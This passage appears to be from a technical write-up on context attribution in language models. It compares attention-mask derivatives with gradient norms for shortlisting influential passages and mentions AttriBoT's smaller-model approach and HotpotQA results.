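They took this derivative with respect to a passage's attention mask instead of its token embeddings. Hiding a passage slightly is equivalent to lowering the attention scores of all its tokens by the same small amount, so the derivative adds up the tokens' signed effects. Unlike gradient norms, these effects can partly cancel for irrelevant tokens. This may make mask derivatives a better basis for a shortlist, but one successful prompt can't establish that. The HotpotQA results described earlier provide stronger support for AttriBoT's shortlist, which uses a smaller language model instead of a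 gradient.
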